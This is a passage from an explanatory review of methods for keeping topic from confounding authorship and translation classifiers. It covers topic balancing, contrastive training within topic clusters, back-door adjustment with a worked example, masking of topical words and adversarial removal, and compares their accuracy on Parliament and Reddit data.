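More recent authorship systems try to represent style and content separately. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses one encoder for each, on the grounds that a single encoder usually mixes them. Current style classifiers still mix the two. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tested one that identified who wrote an abstract with 53.2% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. On versions with the same content in a neutral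 style, its accuracy was still 31.0%.

### Simpler remedies

Researchers can also prevent the shortcut before training by balancing the topics. If they know each text's topic, they can discard texts until every topic contains equally many originals and translations. The number they lose follows from purity. A topic with Oᵢ originals and Tᵢ translations keeps twice the smaller number, so the share of all texts that remains is

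(1/N) Σ 2 min(Oᵢ, Tᵢ) = 2 (1 − purity)

Balancing the main topics at a purity of 0.62 would keep 76% of the Parliament paragraphs, or about 32,000 of the 42,000, but would not balance details such as mentions of Galicia in speeches about fisheries. Using finer topics would balance more of these details but leave fewer texts, because purity would rise. With ten native languages, far more texts would be lost, because each group's posts about Finland would have to be cut to the number from the group that mentions Finland least.

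If a task compares pairs of texts, researchers can control for topic without discarding so much. *AuthorMix* (2026) trains a style encoder on literary texts by contrasting passages by different authors from the same topic cluster. The clusters are found automatically, so people don't have to label topics. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) mentions another approach, which changes the training loss according to how similar the texts are in topic.

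Adjusting for a known confound keeps all the texts. As Kumar and colleagues note, Landeiro Dos Reis and Culotta applied back-door adjustment, a technique from Judea Pearl's work on causality, to text classification in 2018. The classifier receives the topic z as an extra input during training. To classify a new text, one averages its predictions over all topics, weighted by how common each topic is:

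P_adjusted(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the invented corpus with Spanish place names, a paragraph might contain the stylistic cue that occurs in 55% of translations and 45% of originals, and no other cue except possibly a Spanish place name. An unadjusted classifier would give it a 92% probability of being a translation if it names a Spanish place and 47% if it does not. The adjusted probability averages these two figures, weighted by the shares of all paragraphs that do and do not name a Spanish place (16.5% and 83.5%). The result is 0.165 × 0.92 + 0.835 × 0.47 ≈ 54%, whether or not the paragraph names a Spanish place.

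This adjustment requires knowing the topic of every training text, but not of new ones. The classifier loses whatever accuracy topic was providing. With these two cues, accuracy would fall from 63.5% to 55% on texts from the same source, but it would stay at 55% if place names became equally common in both classes. The method works only to the extent that z captures the topic. If z records place names, the classifier can still use mentions of Spanish ministers. Kumar and colleagues note that this work covered only models based on word counts, so it may not carry over to neural networks that learn their own features.

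Leaving out content words requires no topic labels, but someone has to decide which features are free of topic. According to *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Mikros and Argiri tested several supposedly neutral stylistic features and found that many were correlated with topic. Performance can also drop sharply, as the low Reddit scores of Kumar and colleagues' linear classifier without content words show.

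Training on masked text requires a list of topical words, which log-odds scores can identify from the labels alone. Masking names lowered accuracy by three points on the Parliament paragraphs. On Reddit, accuracy after masking 20 words per language was 38.7% on the Europe forums and 21.9% on the others.

Adversarial removal reached 48.8% on the Europe forums, about ten points higher than masking, but the adversarial network was tested with the topical words visible. With the same words masked, it scored 38.7% on the Europe forums, the same as the network trained on masked posts, and 21.6% on the others. Its lead on the Europe forums therefore came from the topical words, which its training was meant to make it ignore.
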